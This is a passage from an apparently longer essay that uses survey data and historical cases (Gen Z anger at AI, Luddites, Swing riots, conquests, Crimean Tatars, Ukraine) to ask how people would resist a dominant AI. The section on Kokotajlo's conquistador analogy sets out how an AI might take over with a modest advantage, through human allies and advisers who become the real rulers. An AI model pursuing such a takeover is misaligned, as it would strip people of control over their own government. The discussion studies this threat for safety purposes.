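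Some young people have made a style out of refusing AI. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *The hottest Gen Z tech trend?* (2026) describes young women who build odd-looking computers called "cyberdecks" and deliberately leave AI out of them. One maker's videos have had tens of millions of views. Back Market, which sells refurbished electronics, reported that its iPod sales rose by almost 50% in 2025, and many of the most wanted models are older than the people buying them. Graduates have also booed commencement speakers who mentioned AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called this "a powerful wake-up call for the tech sector", because young people are usually the first to adopt new technology.

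This could be how one of Mannheim's generation units starts, with a few enthusiasts whose attitude spreads to strangers of the same age. It could also be a fashion, since buying an iPod costs little and commits the buyer to nothing. Thorbecke herself thinks the resistance is probably doomed.

### Are the young angrier than their elders?

Gallup's survey included nobody over 29, so it cannot show whether young Americans are angrier about AI than older Americans. In surveys that do compare age groups, the results depend on the question asked.

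Young adults use AI far more than older adults. Pew found in 2025 that 58% of Americans under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those aged 65 and over. Young adults were also less worried about AI in 2023, when 42% of those under 30 told Pew they felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 61% of those aged 65 and over.

But in a 2025 Pew survey, younger adults were more pessimistic than older ones about how AI would affect people's abilities. About six in ten adults under 30 expected it to make people worse at thinking creatively and at forming meaningful relationships, compared with about four in ten of those aged 65 and over. Young people may know more about these harms because they use AI more, or they may have more to lose because they are still learning to do these things.

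In the replacement example, these results leave even the direction of the change uncertain. New cohorts would slowly make the population more accepting if acceptance depends on general concern about AI, but less accepting if people resist AI because they think it damages human abilities. None of these surveys included a question about whether people would accept being ruled by an AI, and the answers to that could differ from both patterns.

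Americans are also unusually concerned about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea. Older adults were generally warier than younger ones. American surveys of young people may therefore reflect American conditions more than youth.

A larger study supports that caution. Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Only about 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil and around 35% in Japan and Italy. If young people simply accepted the technology they grew up with, rates of use should be more similar in countries with similar access to AI.

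### Young people and AI companions

In the same 16-country study, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports that a similar share of young people had an AI companion in an 11-country survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. Most of those with a companion said they could open up to it more easily than to certain friends or family members.

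Most of these young people are not devoted to their AI companions, though on the argument from affection they should be the most ready to accept an AI in power. In most of the 16 countries, young people were more likely to rate the relationship as medium quality than as high or low. The share who rated it highly ranged from 12% in Poland to almost half in Australia. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so for most of them an AI companion was an addition to human friends.

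Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The researchers could not tell whether loneliness led them to AI, AI made them lonelier, or something else caused both.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, met more people face to face and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they had gone back to AI. Most participants had used AI for practical tasks rather than company, and without it some asked other people for help.

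The participants were not specifically young, and going without AI for two weeks is very different from growing up with it. But the result suggests how AI could weaken opposition without persuading anyone to accept it. Mannheim thought that a generation's politics begins in small groups of people who know each other well. Young people who ask AI for help instead of asking classmates might form fewer such groups, however angry they are.

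### Explanations for the anger

Zach Hrynowski, a Gallup researcher, told Axios that the rise in anger may come from AI's effect on entry-level jobs. He pointed out that the oldest members of Gen Z, who are looking for work or trying to keep their first jobs, are the angriest. Among employed respondents, the share who thought the risks of AI at work outweighed its benefits rose from 37% to 48% in a year. Only 15% thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

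Evidence from 2025 on whether AI was taking those jobs was mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University studied payroll records from millions of American workers. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. Researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found no clear sign that AI had changed the overall mix of American jobs. Both findings can be true, because people in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce. Higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring could also have hurt new graduates.

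As with the layoffs Jedlička discusses, the true cause of graduates' trouble finding work may matter less than what people blame for it. A graduate who has sent out 200 applications and hears every day that AI is replacing junior staff will probably blame AI.

Another possible explanation is schooling. Eight in ten of Gallup's respondents thought that using AI to finish tasks faster would likely make learning harder in the future, and 42% expected AI to harm their critical thinking more than help it. Students who follow the rules on AI may also resent classmates who don't. About four in ten school pupils believed that most or all of their classmates used AI for schoolwork when they were not supposed to.

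But worries about school do not explain why the oldest respondents, most of whom have left school, are the angriest. 56% of school pupils use AI at least weekly, compared with 48% of young adults, and a smaller share of the younger respondents thought AI was very likely to make learning harder. In 2026, 56% of pupils expected to know how to use AI in daily life by the time they left school, up from 44% a year earlier. Worries about school probably contribute to the general unease, but worries about jobs fit the age pattern better.

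A shifting baseline would also fit the finding that the youngest respondents in Gallup's sample are calmer about AI than the 29-year-olds. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, everyone who was 21 or over when surveyed had already turned 17, and no one who was 19 or under had. The youngest were about 10 and may barely remember homework without it. They could be calmer because AI is normal to them, or because they have not yet applied for a job.

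Some young people may also resent having no say. Half of the pupils expected to need AI in their careers, and many young workers have employers who want them to use it. Hrynowski interprets the flat level of use as "reticent acceptance that this technology is here to stay", which looks like acquiescence. In experiments by Laurin and colleagues, people who thought a restriction was certain came to like it better, but many young people seem to think AI is certain and like it less each year. They may think the terms on which they will have to use it are still open, and people in those experiments resisted a restriction most when they thought they had a chance of avoiding it.

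### Whether the anger will last

Gallup's results do not show a lasting cohort effect. They cover only one year, and excitement fell by 14 points, which is too much to explain by people entering and leaving the group. Gen Z is a fixed set of birth years, so Gallup surveyed members of largely the same cohort in 2025 and 2026. Even if it had surveyed the same ages each year, only about one sixteenth of a group aged 14 to 29 would have been new, which could move any answer by about six points at most. Many young people must have changed their minds, and one year of ageing is unlikely to explain why so many did. The most likely explanation is a period effect, which may have affected their parents too.

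Young people's anger at AI grew within a year, and it could fall just as quickly if AI companies start hiring graduates in large numbers, or if a model cures a disease that young people fear.

Still, a period effect can turn into a cohort effect if it reaches people while they are impressionable. Yair Ghitza, Andrew Gelman and Jonathan Auerbach estimated from decades of American voting that political events around the age of 18 shape a person's later party preference about three times as strongly as events at 40. That supports Mannheim's view that the late teens matter most. The teenagers in Gallup's sample are that age now, although they are less angry than the people in their late twenties.

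To find out whether the anger lasts, researchers would have to follow these people as they age. If those who were 25 in 2026 are more hostile to AI at 40 than people who reach 40 before and after them, a cohort effect is the most likely explanation. If today's 14-year-olds become angry when they start looking for work and calm down once they have careers, the anger belongs to a stage of life. In that case there would be new angry 25-year-olds every year, but the anger would never spread to the population as a whole.

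Lasting anger might not turn people against AI rule. Paola Giuliano and Antonio Spilimbergo used regional differences in the severity of recessions to compare Americans who had lived through one between the ages of 18 and 25 with those who had not. Those who had were more likely to believe that success depends on luck and to want the government to redistribute income, and these views lasted. People who lost their first jobs to AI might therefore spend their lives demanding a share of what AI produces, which a dominant AI could grant without giving up any power.

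## Machine breaking in early nineteenth-century England

Jedlička cites two English revolts as precedents for resistance to AI. Luddites began attacking textile machinery in 1811, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing riots of 1830. Young workers have had only a few years to react to AI, but historians can follow what happened in the English workers' trades and districts for decades after the revolts.

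### The Luddites

The Luddites were mostly skilled textile workers who claimed to follow a mythical General Ludd. The revolt began in the Nottinghamshire stocking trade, where most knitters worked in villages on frames rented from merchants called hosiers. In February 1811, as Griffin recounts in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, knitters in the village of Arnold removed wires from the frames and left them in local churches as "hostages" for the hosiers' good behaviour. The hosiers did not give in. On 11 March magistrates dispersed a crowd of knitters who had gathered to complain in Nottingham's market place, and that night some of the knitters smashed about 60 frames at Arnold.

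The knitters wanted fair piece rates, wages in cash rather than goods, and no more hiring of people who had not served an apprenticeship. They also wanted hosiers to stop using wide frames to make "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn together from pieces of knitted cloth. In November they attacked a hosier's house at Bulwell. One attacker died of a gunshot, but the others got in and broke the furniture and all the wide frames, leaving the standard ones alone. Later they also broke some standard frames because hosiers paid low rates for work on them or employed women.

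The attacks spread north in early 1812. Yorkshire's croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with hand shears weighing 40 or 50 pounds, broke the shearing frames that did the same job but required less skill to operate. In Lancashire and Cheshire, crowds attacked factories with power looms, often during food riots. Luddites opposed the power loom mainly in these two counties, though Jedlička describes the Luddites in general as its opponents.

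Within a fortnight, croppers and frightened owners around Leeds had disabled most shearing frames outside the largest mills. The croppers then targeted these mills. In April, armed defenders at Rawfolds Mill drove off an attack and killed two Luddites. Later that month, Luddites murdered William Horsfall, who owned another mill.

Parliament had by then made death the maximum penalty for frame-breaking, up from fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. According to Hobsbawm (1952) in *The machine breakers*, the government deployed 12,000 troops, far more than the Duke of Wellington took to fight Napoleon's army in Portugal and Spain in 1808. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged three men for Horsfall's murder and, eight days later, fourteen more for the attack on Rawfolds and for robberies in search of weapons. Executed Today's *1813* records that the fourteen left 56 children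 fatherless.

Force only partly explains why the movement ended. Binfield (2004), in *Luddites and Luddism*, also lists some concessions on wages, lower food prices and the repeal of wartime trade restrictions that had cut the industry off from foreign customers. If cheaper food and better trade helped calm the Luddites, machines cannot have been their only grievance.

### The Swing riots

Farm labourers threshed grain by hand through the winter, beating it loose from its husks. This work provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much, and a water-driven one about ten times as much, according to Caprettini and Voth (2020) in *Rage against the Machines*.

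On 24 August 1830 about two dozen men broke a threshing machine at Wingmore in Kent, after a group of labourers, craftsmen and small farmers had warned local farmers to stop using such machines. The men and their allies later destroyed others nearby. The court could have transported them for seven years but sentenced them to four days in gaol, partly for fear of reprisals. Griffin argues that labourers elsewhere took the light sentence as a vindication, and that it turned a local dispute into a much wider movement. In Granovetter's model of crowds, such a sentence would lower the threshold for joining in for many people at once.

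Farmers began to receive threatening letters signed "Swing". By 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on officials. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. They also demanded higher wages and more generous poor relief, and some gangs asked farmers to pay them for breaking the machines.

Many people in authority sympathised with the machine breakers. Hobsbawm quotes a magistrates' clerk in Wiltshire who reported that farmers were putting their own machines out for the mob to destroy. So many magistrates advised farmers to give up their machines that the Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, had to remind the magistrates that the law protected machines like any other property.

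The government nevertheless sent troops and set up special courts. Griffin gives totals from the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé: 1,976 cases, 19 executions, 644 prison sentences and 505 people transported. This was the largest single act of transportation in British history.

### What the machine breakers wanted

The Luddite knitters chose carefully which knitting frames to break, and such frames had been in use for about two centuries by 1811. Threshing machines had been in West Sussex for nearly 40 years before labourers there attacked them in 1830. The workers' fears were also reasonable. The economist David Ricardo, quoted in Social Europe's *Death To Machines?*, concluded that their belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error". Yet "Luddite" is still an insult for someone who blindly hates technology, and some historians once saw the movement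 in much the same way. Hobsbawm quotes a 1950 book that called it a "pointless, frenzied, industrial Jacquerie", after a medieval French peasant revolt.

Hobsbawm argues that much machine breaking was "collective bargaining by riot", in which workers destroyed an employer's property to win better terms. It suited people who could not easily strike, such as knitters, who were scattered across many villages and had no strike funds. An employer could usually find somebody desperate enough to keep working during a strike, but a broken frame stopped work even if some knitters were willing to continue. The method had also worked before. Miners in Northumberland won a large pay rise in the 1740s after burning pit-head machinery, and in 1765 they won the right to choose their employer when their annual contracts ended.

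Hobsbawm accepts that the croppers and the farm labourers did want to get rid of the machines that replaced them. But he thinks even they objected to losing their livelihood and independence rather than to technical progress as such. Miners accepted new methods that left their position unchanged, and printers objected little to power presses.

E. P. Thompson (1963) put more weight on the rights that workers believed they already had. In *The Making of the English Working Class*, he set out to rescue the Luddites and other losers of the period from "the enormous condescension of posterity". In his view, they were defending customs and old laws about wages and apprenticeship, which Parliament was scrapping in favour of a free market. In 1809 it repealed the laws restricting who could work in the woollen trades, despite years of petitions. The knitters had a royal charter of 1663 that allowed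 their company to regulate the trade, and the company had won a court case in 1808. Binfield describes a declaration of January 1812 in which Luddites claimed that this charter outranked the new law against frame-breaking.

These explanations are compatible, since a knitter could break a frame to force up his pay and also believe that the charter entitled him to do it. But they fit some regions better than others. The croppers had no charter, and one of their leaflets called for the overthrow of the government. In *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task-scapes' in 1812*, Navickas objects to any single story about the Luddites and stresses local disputes and customs.

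Under a dominant AI, people could bargain by riot whenever they could damage something their opponent valued, but those born after a custom had disappeared could not easily defend it.

### Did threshing machines cause the riots?

Caprettini and Voth tested whether threshing machines helped cause the Swing riots or just happened to be in the same places. No register of the machines existed, so they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers published between 1800 and July 1830. They found 549 advertisements, either for farms that came with a machine or from manufacturers naming their customers. They added machines mentioned in official farming surveys and compared the result with a list of riots in 9,674 parishes.

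Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one. This does not prove that machines caused riots, because parishes where farmers bought machines may already have been more discontented. The comparison could also understate the machines' effect if farmers who expected trouble avoided buying them.

The researchers therefore used soil type to test whether the machines caused the riots. Early machines threshed only wheat profitably, and English farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soils because heavy clay was hard to work. Parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines for a reason unrelated to their labourers' mood. If they also had fewer riots, and soil affected riots only through machines, then the machines were a cause. Economists call a variable used in this way an instrument.

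After adjusting for population, occupations and distance from the first riots, among other things, a parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a parish with none, and 0.218 fewer riots. The estimated effect of one machine is the ratio of the two:

0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4 extra riots.

That effect is very large, since the average parish had only 0.31 riots. A simple comparison that ignores soil gives about 0.4 extra riots per machine. Much of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from machines that the newspapers never mentioned. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but the researchers had found advertisements for machines in only 36 of them, or about one in nine. If each recorded machine stands for roughly nine real ones, the effect falls to about 0.7 riots per machine, still more than double the average. This is only a rough correction, and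 the study supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

The method would fail if wheat districts were more rebellious for some other reason. Caprettini and Voth found that soil was unrelated to poor relief, population density or unrest before 1830. The check on earlier unrest is fairly weak, however, because they could find only 679 incidents in the seven decades before the riots. They say that bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the riots. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compares the outbreak to a wildfire.

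The link between machines and riots seems to have been much weaker where labourers had other ways to make a living. It was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns as in the more distant half, presumably because labourers near towns could leave for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more common land, making private property of fields where villagers once grazed their animals. These comparisons do not use the soil method, so they are only suggestive. In a blog post for LSE, the researchers recommend welfare and alternative jobs rather than slower adoption of new technology.

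If the same pattern held for AI, people would be angriest where it took their jobs and left them no other work. An AI that could do nearly every job might put most people in the position of labourers in a remote wheat parish, unless it also gave them an income.

### Whether the riots slowed the machines

The farm labourers had the most success. In many districts threshing machines did not return to general use until the start of the 1840s, which Griffin considers arguably the riots' greatest achievement. Most of the wage rises disappeared much sooner. In the 2017 working paper of *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. The version published in 2020 omits this claim, so the claim is weaker evidence than the rest of the study.

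Textile workers also sometimes delayed the adoption of machines. Protests kept the spinning jenny out of wide use in Somerset until the late 1780s, and attacks by Wiltshire's cloth finishers in 1802 held back machines there for several years. But the Luddites of Yorkshire and Lancashire could not stop the factories. They had most success against small workshops, while the large mills that could afford armed guards survived. The attacks may have helped the biggest owners by damaging their smaller rivals.

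Fear led some farmers to stop using machines that nobody had attacked. Navickas cites the diary of Matthew Tomlinson, a farmer near Wakefield, who wrote in April 1812 that many of his neighbours had taken down their threshing machines because of rumours. Tomlinson kept his running because he thought panicking farmers were giving labourers the idea of attacking machines, but he sat up one night with a loaded gun to guard his grain. Two weeks later somebody burned a threshing machine about six miles away.

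Hobsbawm could not say how much of the delay was due to the workers and how much to employers who had never much wanted the machines. Farmers could cheaply go back to threshing with flails when labour was plentiful, and some were glad of the excuse, but a cotton manufacturer who gave up power looms would soon lose business to one who kept them. Most uses of AI are more like the power loom, because those who use it face similar competition.

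### The next generation

A child who was five during the Luddite attacks was 35 in 1842, when strikers in Lancashire and Yorkshire stopped mills by pulling the plugs from the steam boilers. This emptied the boilers but left the engines intact. Most of the strikers depended on the mills for work, and they wanted their wages restored rather than the factories removed. Many also supported Chartism, the mass movement that demanded the vote for all men.

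Hobsbawm finds that unions in most industries also gave up trying to keep machines out. Instead they tried to "capture" them, reserving the work on them for union members on union pay and conditions. Unions did this patchily after the 1840s and more generally after the mid-1890s, when anyone who remembered the Luddites was very old. On the whole, later generations accepted the machines and fought over who controlled them and who got the money.

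Writers disagree about whether this counts as continued resistance. Binfield sees Luddism as an important step towards trade unions. *Who Killed Ned Ludd?*, a polemic in the anarchist magazine *Fifth Estate*, blames unions for teaching workers to accept the factory order. Navickas rejects the idea that workers advanced from riots to unions in stages, and the knitters' history supports that objection. They formed an association in 1776–7 and helped to elect a sympathetic member of Parliament. They broke some 300 frames only after Parliament rejected a bill to regulate their trade.

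The knitters also provide some evidence that resistance can pass from one generation to the next. London knitters were breaking frames in the 1710s, a century before the Luddites. The name "Ludd" supposedly came from a Ned Lud who smashed frames in Leicester in 1779. Even if he never existed, the knitters of 1811 had inherited a method, a set of grievances and a belief in their charter. An apprenticeship could pass these on along with the skill, but only while the trade survived.

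It is harder to show that machine breakers' own children became trade unionists or Chartists. Thompson traces a sequence of popular movements from the Luddites through the risings and mass meetings of 1817 and 1819 to Chartism, and argues that by 1832 most English working people felt they had common interests against their employers and rulers. Some people took part in more than one of these movements. Jeremiah Brandreth, who was executed for leading an armed rising at Pentrich in Derbyshire in 1817, had been a Luddite six years earlier, according to History of Information. Because he took part in both himself, his case is not evidence about the next generation.

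A district could stay rebellious even if its families did not pass down their opposition, because industrial towns grew quickly and many of their later radicals had moved there from elsewhere. A better test would be to trace named families, such as the 56 children left by the men hanged at York, through later union and Chartist records. Without that, there is stronger evidence that opposition was passed down within trades and communities than from parent to child.

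In the countryside, by contrast, labourers rarely attacked threshing machines after the early 1830s, partly because so few were left, though they continued to set fire to farm property. In 1834 a court transported the farm workers of Tolpuddle after they formed a union. The Dorset landlord who pursued them had earlier led mounted troops against the Swing rioters. Farm workers did not form national unions until the 1870s.

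### How far the precedent applies to AI

The machine breakers had human opponents who could make a deal. A hosier whose frames had been broken could stop his losses by paying workers more. Workers could also appeal to Parliament. After weavers rioted in the 1720s, it approved a collective agreement that gave them much of what they wanted, though by 1812 it firmly supported the manufacturers. A dominant AI might bargain if people could damage something it needed, but no court or parliament could make it keep an agreement.

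The harm also fell mainly on particular trades. Croppers faced ruin while other people got cheaper cloth, so the croppers had strong motives to resist but limited numbers. A dominant AI would affect everybody, which would give opponents far more potential allies. It might also make them harder to organise, because they wouldn't share a craft and a charter as a village of knitters did.

The most important difference from a dominant AI is that these machines did not govern. A threshing machine could not identify the men who broke it, and the people responsible for protecting it did not always try very hard. Hobsbawm reports that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a Luddite, although many small masters must have known who had broken their frames. A dominant AI with cameras and its own police would not depend on neighbours to inform or magistrates to be strict.

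Machine breaking is therefore most relevant to a situation where AI outperforms people but has no authority over them. It is also somewhat relevant to a few people ruling through AI, because mill owners had the backing of a Parliament that hardly any of their workers could vote for. That comparison is limited, because the owners still needed workers and the government needed soldiers. Machine breaking provides almost no evidence about open rule by an AI.

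Machine breaking is a more useful comparison for gradual disempowerment. Hobsbawm points out that employers tended to introduce machines in good years, when jobs were plentiful and few people objected. When hard times returned, other workers were already running the machines, and the people they had replaced were outside the factory with little bargaining power left. If AI spreads in the same way, people may become angry only after they have lost their leverage.

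## How conquered peoples and their descendants responded to a stronger power

Conquest is the closest precedent for open rule by a dominant AI, although the rulers were human. Unlike the machines that the Luddites broke, conquerors governed people, and many had better weapons and knew more about the wider world than their subjects did. Researchers can also survey the descendants of some conquered peoples to check whether opposition passed from parents to children.

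### Joining the stronger side

Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. The Aztec Empire had millions of subjects but also enemies. One was Tlaxcala, a small independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded and cut off from salt and cotton. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés for about two weeks, failed to destroy his force, and then decided to use it against the Aztecs.

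The Tlaxcalans soon had a good chance to change their minds about siding with the Spanish. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spanish out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of them. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, where the Tlaxcalans could have killed them. Instead, the Tlaxcalans took them in after bargaining for a share of the spoils and freedom from tribute. In 1521 Cortés besieged Tenochtitlan with about 1,000 Spaniards and tens of thousands of native allies. Smallpox had killed thousands in the city, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives the epidemic as much weight as Spanish arms and strategy in explaining why the city fell.

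Cortés then imposed Spanish authority on his allies too. The Tlaxcalans kept their nobles and much of their local government, which was more than most of their neighbours kept. But they still had to pay tribute, they spent decades petitioning the Spanish crown for the rewards they thought they had earned, and epidemics killed most of them within a century.

The Tlaxcalans sided with the Spanish because they were choosing between an enemy they knew and a few hundred strangers who looked controllable. A government that is losing a war, or a minority that lives in fear of its own police, might accept an AI's help for the same reason and find afterwards that it could not end the alliance. The Tlaxcalans had no fondness for Spain, and an AI's allies likewise would not have to be the loyalists Jedlička describes, who depend on AI for money or affection.

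### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI takeover

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, brought Cortés into the debate about AI with a forum essay in 2020. In the essay and a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he argues that an AI would not need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over.

The essay describes how Cortés defeated the Aztecs, how Francisco Pizarro defeated the Incas, and how Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about 1,000 European soldiers, seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. All three had some advantage in technology, but Kokotajlo doubts that it was enough on its own. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo guesses that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they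 had practice. The people they attacked had never dealt with anything like them, but Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been building forts along the African coast for generations.

An AI might therefore need only a modest advantage over people in weapons, planning and persuasion. Kokotajlo adds that a takeover might look like a war between groups of people rather than between humans and robots. One group with AI advisers could defeat another, and the advisers could become the real rulers, with obedient humans putting down revolts by the rest.

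Readers of the essay objected that disease was the main reason the conquests in the Americas succeeded. Kokotajlo first accepted that the essay's lesson might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. Kokotajlo points out that disease did not help Afonso. But Afonso took ports rather than empires, and in 1513 he failed to capture Aden, which he needed to close the Red Sea to rival traders.

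Other expeditions with similar advantages ended in disaster. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survived. The Spanish did not conquer the last independent Maya kingdom until 1697. These failures suggest that three successes are poor evidence of how often such conquests succeed, though they are consistent with Kokotajlo's claim, which is only that a small force can occasionally conquer a much larger one.

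How a dominant AI could arise depends largely on how people respond to it. Cortés could not have besieged Tenochtitlan without local allies such as the Tlaxcalans. If nobody were willing to help an AI in the same way, it would have to build its own army before it could take power by force.

### Prophets and the return of the dead

Some peoples who could not defeat a stronger power looked for supernatural help. By 1856 the Xhosa of southern Africa had lost much of their land in a series of wars against European settlers and the British army, and a cattle disease from Europe was killing their herds. That year a girl of about 15 called Nongqawuse said spirits had told her that if the Xhosa killed their cattle, destroyed their grain and stopped planting, the dead would rise with healthy new herds and the settlers would vanish into the sea.

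Sarhili, the most senior Xhosa king, believed her. The historian Jeff Peires estimates that the Xhosa killed some 400,000 cattle and that about 40,000 people starved to death. When a promised date passed without a miracle, believers turned against the families that had kept their cattle and blamed them. Sir George Grey, the British governor, used the famine to break the power of the chiefs and take more land. He also sent tens of thousands of hungry people to work for the colonists, so the attempt to get rid of the British left the survivors far more dependent on them.

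From 1889 Wovoka, a Northern Paiute prophet in Nevada, taught that the dead would return to a renewed earth if people danced, worked hard and lived in peace with the whites. His Ghost Dance reached the Lakota in 1890, soon after the US government had taken some nine million acres of their land and cut their rations. Some Lakota dancers wore shirts that they believed would stop bullets.

Officials mistook the dancing, which was part of a religious movement, for preparations for war and called in the army. On 29 December 1890, while soldiers were disarming a Lakota band at Wounded Knee, somebody fired a shot. The soldiers then killed perhaps 250 to 300 people, many of them women and children. Some communities elsewhere went on dancing for years.

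In his 1956 article *Revitalization Movements*, the anthropologist Anthony Wallace defined a revitalization movement as a "deliberate, organized, conscious effort" to build a more satisfying culture, whether or not it succeeds. He argued that these movements follow a common course. Everyone has a mental picture of the world and of how to get by in it, which he called a "mazeway". Conquest, an epidemic or rapid change can make this picture useless. Individuals feel the strain first. Then the culture starts to break down, and people drink heavily, fight more or become apathetic. Eventually somebody, often a prophet who has had a vision, develops a new picture, wins followers and organises them. The leaders adjust the message when people object to it, and if enough people adopt it, life settles into a new pattern.

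Wallace studied the Seneca prophet Handsome Lake, who began having visions in 1799, after his people had lost most of their land to the new United States. He condemned alcohol and encouraged men to take up farming, which had been women's work. The religion he founded still has followers.

In Wallace's view, a movement's success depends mainly on how realistic its doctrine is and how much force its opponents use. Handsome Lake's programme was practical and no army attacked it. The cattle-killing failed because the dead did not rise, and the Lakota dancers met overwhelming force. The theory fits all three cases, but a doctrine's realism is easier to judge once the outcome is known.

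A dominant AI might set off such movements by making many people's mazeways, their mental pictures of themselves and their society, useless at once. Some movements might forbid all contact with the AI, and others might worship it. People might start a hopeless revolt even if they knew how powerful the AI was. The Xhosa had fought the British for decades and knew their strength well, and the prophecy appealed to them partly because ordinary war had already failed.

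### Refusing or copying the stronger culture

In a 1948 essay on Islam and the West, the historian Arnold Toynbee distinguished responses by what people did with the stronger power's culture. "Zealots", named after the Jewish rebels against Rome, retreat into their own tradition and fight with its weapons. "Herodians", named after King Herod, who worked with Rome, learn the stronger power's methods to survive.

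Toynbee thought Zealots usually lose, unless a desert or mountain range protects them. Herodians have better prospects, but they imitate more than they create, and most of their people may gain little. The most successful Herodians of modern times were Japan's leaders, who copied Western industry, law and military training after the United States used warships to press the country to open its ports in the 1850s. Japan defeated Russia in 1905.

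Many people resist a stronger power in some ways and accept it in others. Handsome Lake defended a Seneca religion while adopting American ways of farming, and Wovoka told his followers to work for white people while they waited for the world to change.

The Herodian response may not be possible under a dominant AI. Japanese officers could learn whatever European officers knew, but people cannot learn to think at the speed of a computer. De Garis's Cyborgs, who would add artificial parts to their brains, come closest to Toynbee's Herodians. If they succeeded, they might become part of the power they meant to match. The Zealot response resembles Amish withdrawal, except that Zealots fight.

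### Three generations of Crimean Tatars

In May 1944 the Soviet government accused the Crimean Tatars of collaborating with the Germans and deported about 200,000 of them, mostly to Central Asia. By various estimates, 27% to 46% of the deportees died of hunger and disease within three years. The authorities did not let the survivors return until 1989. About 300,000 people then moved to Crimea, more than had been deported, so most of them must have been born in exile and known Crimea only from other people's memories.

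In 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, the political scientists Noam Lupu and Leonid Peisakhin surveyed three generations of about 300 Crimean Tatar families, publishing the results in 2017. All the families had gone through the deportation, but some had lost more relatives than others. Lupu and Peisakhin argued that hunger and disease had killed people regardless of their politics, so families that lost many relatives should have been similar beforehand to those that lost few.

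The descendants of those who suffered more identified more strongly with their ethnic group and were more hostile towards Russia. They also supported the Crimean Tatar leadership more and participated more in politics, but they were no more radical in religion. In the survey, children's political identities resembled those of their parents and grandparents, which suggests that families passed these attitudes down.

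This is some of the best evidence that opposition can pass down within families, and it counts against Mannheim's belief that borrowed memories do not last. The main weakness is that the researchers relied on families' own accounts of their losses. A family that hates Russia may keep a more careful count of its dead, or tell the story more often. The Tatars also had a national movement that kept the hope of return alive, so the results may not apply to a people without one.

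### Loyalty under threat in Ukraine

The famine of 1932–34 killed more than three million people in Soviet Ukraine, about a tenth of the population. Historians still argue over whether Stalin meant to starve Ukrainians. However the shortage began, officials responded by confiscating food, raising the quotas of villages that had fallen short and stopping peasants from leaving to look for food.

Rozenas and Zhukov (2019), in *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty*, followed 386 Ukrainian districts through the next eight decades. Earlier researchers had found that repression could frighten people into obedience or turn them against the ruler. Rozenas and Zhukov proposed that the same community could respond either way. Under their theory, those who remember the worst violence will be the most careful to look loyal while they think the ruler can still punish them, and the quickest to oppose the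 ruler once that threat fades.

Districts where more people starved may have differed from others in ways that also affected their politics. The researchers therefore used unusual weather in 1931 and 1932 as an instrument, much as Caprettini and Voth used soil to study threshing machines. Bad weather reduced the harvest and so led to more deaths, but should not otherwise have affected how people voted decades later. Survey respondents in districts with worse weather were more likely to call the famine genocide, which suggests that people there did not blame the weather instead of Moscow.

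The results below show how much opposition to Moscow changed, in standard deviations, when the famine death rate was twice as high. A standard deviation measures how much districts typically differ.

| Behaviour | Threat of punishment by Moscow | Change in opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to pro-Soviet partisans, 1941–44 | Mostly weak | +0.77 |
| Votes against the Soviet candidate, 1946–58 | Strong | −0.45 |
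| Anti-Soviet protests, 1987–91 | Mostly weak | +0.45 |
| Votes against pro-Russian parties, 2002–14 | Weak | +0.36 |
| Protests under President Yanukovych, 2009–13 | Weak | +0.50 |

The reversal during the Second World War took only about three years. When the German army controlled Ukraine in 1941, partisans loyal to Moscow had the most difficulty in the districts that had starved most. This difference shrank as the war went on, and by 1944, as the Red Army and the Soviet secret police returned, those districts opposed the partisans less than others did.

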